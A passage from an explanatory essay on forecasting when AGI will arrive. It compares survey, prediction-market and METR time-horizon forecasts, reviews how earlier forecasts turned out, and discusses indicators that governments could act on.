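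AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends publishing a range instead of a single year. It pools the questions about tasks and occupations and finds a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range shows the uncertainty better than a single year would, but it is wide partly because it combines two questions that people answer very differently.

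The newest survey has further limits. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the academic venues where AI Impacts found researchers to invite. The answers were also 21 months old when the survey was published. Respondents gave them before AI agents could work on a program for hours, so the 2042 date is weak evidence of how researchers reacted to the models of 2026.

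The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts and skilled general forecasters, had a different problem with wording. Its report originally gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers objected, and a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" would give this answer, and would be giving the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 2030 would be a borderline case, with 23 panellists in 100 choosing "rapid", would give the same answer.

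The following table puts each forecast next to the event it predicts.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people (FAOL) | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, assuming it happens before 2100 |
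| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a pronoun test and a mathematics exam, and learns an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assembles a model car, and does well on exams in many subjects and on programming problems | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, late 2025 | AGI, for which the group's nearest milestone is AI that matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 2030 |
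| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

The institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Their median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, half of 80%, so the date with even odds is later than 2050.

Metaculus dates are early partly because the questions use targets that a referee can check. Sarma and colleagues point out that such targets are narrower than what most people mean by AGI, and so easier to reach. A system could assemble the model car and pass every exam without being able to hold down a job. The dates can also move for reasons largely unrelated to general intelligence. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the date for "weakly general AI" moved ten months later, while the date for the stricter question moved eight months earlier. By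 Mollick's count, the Atari game was the only requirement left for "weakly general AI", and AI companies have little commercial reason to train a general-purpose model to play it.

Definitions cannot fully explain why the forecasts differ. HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should arrive after the institute's version of AGI, which requires neither. Yet AI Impacts' respondents expect HLMI eight years before the other group expects AGI. The two groups must also disagree about the technology or answer differently.

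### Projecting the trend

Forecasters use METR's time horizon trend more than any other. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes means that it completes about half of the tasks that take a person three and a half hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

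METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In the spring of 2026, METR measured a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has few that are long enough. Longer tasks are expensive to make because finding out how long each one takes means paying experts for weeks of work.

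The growth rate depends on which years a forecaster includes. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months, though the institute's figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and wants to know when it will reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. That is 10.4 times the starting horizon, which takes 3.4 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times the starting horizon, which takes seven doublings.

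| Doubling time | Time to reach a work-month | Time to reach a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

Switching from the fastest trend to the slowest delays the work-month milestone by 14 months. Keeping the four-month trend but choosing the work-year milestone instead also delays the date by 14 months. This comparison understates how much the choice of milestone can matter, because both milestones concern the same kind of task. Switching from AI Impacts' question about tasks to its question about occupations moves the date by 56 years, far more than switching between these doubling times does.

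An error in the starting point matters less. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time earlier. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced some recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction in the starting point would make the dates about a third of a doubling time later, or six weeks on the four-month trend.

The required success rate matters more, because few employers would accept a worker who failed at half of their projects. If a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, requiring 80% adds 2.3 doublings, which take seven, nine or 16 months, depending on the trend.

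Another way of measuring progress shows a slower trend. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs, collecting more than 60,000 ratings. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same 15 months, a horizon that doubled every 89 days would have grown about 35-fold.

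Both trends could be accurate. If success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length of task that models complete half the time. This horizon would then grow very rapidly, even as an employer who cares about the failure rate on a typical task saw steady progress. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 leading models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success, but only at "minimally sufficient quality".

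Any projection also assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods were enough. Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will happen by extending a trend. Alexander thinks a shortage of computing power from about 2028 could slow progress, and that AI's help with research could speed it up. He says one of the biggest gaps in his model is how strong that feedback will be, and he doubts that anyone else knows either.

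### Adding the delay

AI has already passed several milestones that people once considered momentous. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, but that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

The imitation test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, was the best known of these milestones. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. The result had little effect. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July because a cheaper model did most things about as well. The public had taken up chatbots long before they could reliably pass as human. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of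 its launch in 2022.

Olympiad mathematics was a much better sign of later progress. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving such problems. If the solution is correct, AI went from solving school competition problems to solving one of the hardest research problems in little more than a year.

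But progress in mathematics did not spread to the rest of the economy at the same speed, as the slow rise in the Census Bureau's adoption figures shows. A company can produce a proof without finding customers for it or changing how anyone else works.

After AI masters a benchmark, researchers usually write a harder one. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. Leading models then clustered in the high 80s, so the test could no longer separate them. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The same model still failed most of the business tasks in AutomationBench.

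AI tools can also score highly without helping their users. METR found in a randomised trial, described by Sarma and colleagues, that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason not to infer a benefit from a score or from what users say.

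These cases suggest that the delay varies too much for a forecaster to add the same number of years to every milestone. It was short where a computer or an expert could check the result and few other people had to act. Alexander's estimate of even odds that the delay for knowledge work will be less than ten years is reasonable as an average, but it covers settings as different as software companies and courts.

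Choosing a milestone closer to the impact shortens the delay between the two but makes the trend harder to project. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Much of the delay would be over by the time AI met that definition. But no test measures how far AI is from that threshold, so forecasters cannot extrapolate to it as METR's readers extrapolate to a horizon of one work-month, a milestone that is easy to date but hard to interpret.

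Forecasters have tried to estimate what month-long projects would mean for AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study about the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, gave 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If the 18% is the superforecasters' figure, as seems likely, they would more than double their estimate after this milestone but still consider such an acceleration unlikely.

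### How earlier forecasts turned out

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. Quantities it could measure, such as test scores, had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would solve 85% of the problems in a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best solved about 75%. Most predictions about the general course of events were on schedule.

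AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and placed the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take about 35 months, moving it to March 2028. The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, but they reported a result that counted against them. A one-year slip is small beside the decades that separate the forecasts in the table above. The grades cover only the scenario's opening months, before AI was supposed to speed up research much, so they cannot show whether its later, more dramatic claims were right.

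People who extrapolated METR's older trend made the opposite mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the best model 13 months later would have had a horizon of about three and a half hours. METR measured at least 16 hours, more than four times as long.

Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics too. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Even after AI succeeded, experts disagreed about what would come next. In a 2025 survey of the institute's panel, which Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

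Accurate short-term forecasts are little evidence of who is right about AGI. In a survey of predictions for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates are decades apart. They can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to automated research or a transformed economy, so more years of accurate benchmark predictions would not settle their dispute.

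Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. The latest AI Impacts survey fits that pattern, placing HLMI 18 years ahead, but the 2016 survey placed it 45 years ahead, well outside that range.

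Forecasts from surveys, prediction sites and models based on computing power have all moved earlier since 2020. Sarma and colleagues treat this shift as one of the more reliable signals available because they consider the methods independent. But the forecasts are less independent than they look, since Alexander and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's horizons, and people who forecast on Metaculus can read both. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, that error could have pulled several forecasts in the same direction.

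### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AGI can also affect when AGI arrives. Moore's Law began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry then used it to plan research and investment. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's later remark that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not match that rate.

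Predicting an early date for AGI could work in the same way by attracting money and researchers. It could also frighten people into slowing down. When Amodei issued his warnings in the autumn of 2026, he also proposed a speed limit, and Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. If all progress had stopped for those six weeks, it would have fallen behind the four-month trend by about a third of a doubling. One company's delay therefore hardly changes the extrapolated dates, but the compulsory waits Amodei proposed could change them a lot.

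Forecasts that influence people are hard to grade. If a government reads that AI will be able to help terrorists make a biological weapon by 2028 and tightens control of the necessary materials, it may prevent an attack. Someone checking the forecast later could then conclude that it was alarmist. To grade it fairly, they would need to know whether an attack would have happened without the new controls, which nobody can observe.

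Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change if governments limited computing power or investment fell by half. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would make it less likely. Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions ever comes about, but they address the choice the official has to make.

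### Acting on indicators instead of dates

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Some preparations must begin before any such signal, because unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up and would come too late if started only when jobs began to disappear. Money spent on people who can evaluate AI systems would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050.

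*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists signs that the public could check, most of which should have been visible by 2026 if AGI was only a few years away. Some have appeared. Spending on data centres has kept growing fast, and AI agents now work on programs for hours. Others are missing or doubtful. For example, most American firms still do not use AI. The essay's author also expected at least one fundamentally new technique each year, preferably one that let models keep learning on the job, and had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 even in the fast scenario. The mixed results two years later are no reason to bring that date forward.

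Sarma and colleagues' two triggers for reassessment are hard to apply. One requires AI to "substantially" automate more than half of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, and concludes that leading companies are close to handing over the execution of research work entirely. At Anthropic, AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of research but leads only 26% of it. AI therefore passed this trigger some time ago if collaboration counts as substantial automation, but is only about halfway there if it has to lead.

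The other trigger is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is 2.3 doublings from a horizon of 16 hours. From March 2026, AI would reach that point in about October 2026 on the 89-day trend, around the end of 2026 on the four-month trend and in July 2027 on the seven-month trend. AI may therefore have passed this trigger already, but METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

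Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. They argue that officials cannot specify the right threshold in advance, that experts will dispute its meaning when AI reaches it, and that the right response will depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. This is sensible advice for a government choosing between many policies, but it allows an official who has promised only to reassess to do so and then take no action. A government could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand who will make the measurement, what success rate counts and how soon it must publish a decision. For the trigger about software projects, it would also have to pay for tests that last several weeks, and do so before the models that require them arrive.
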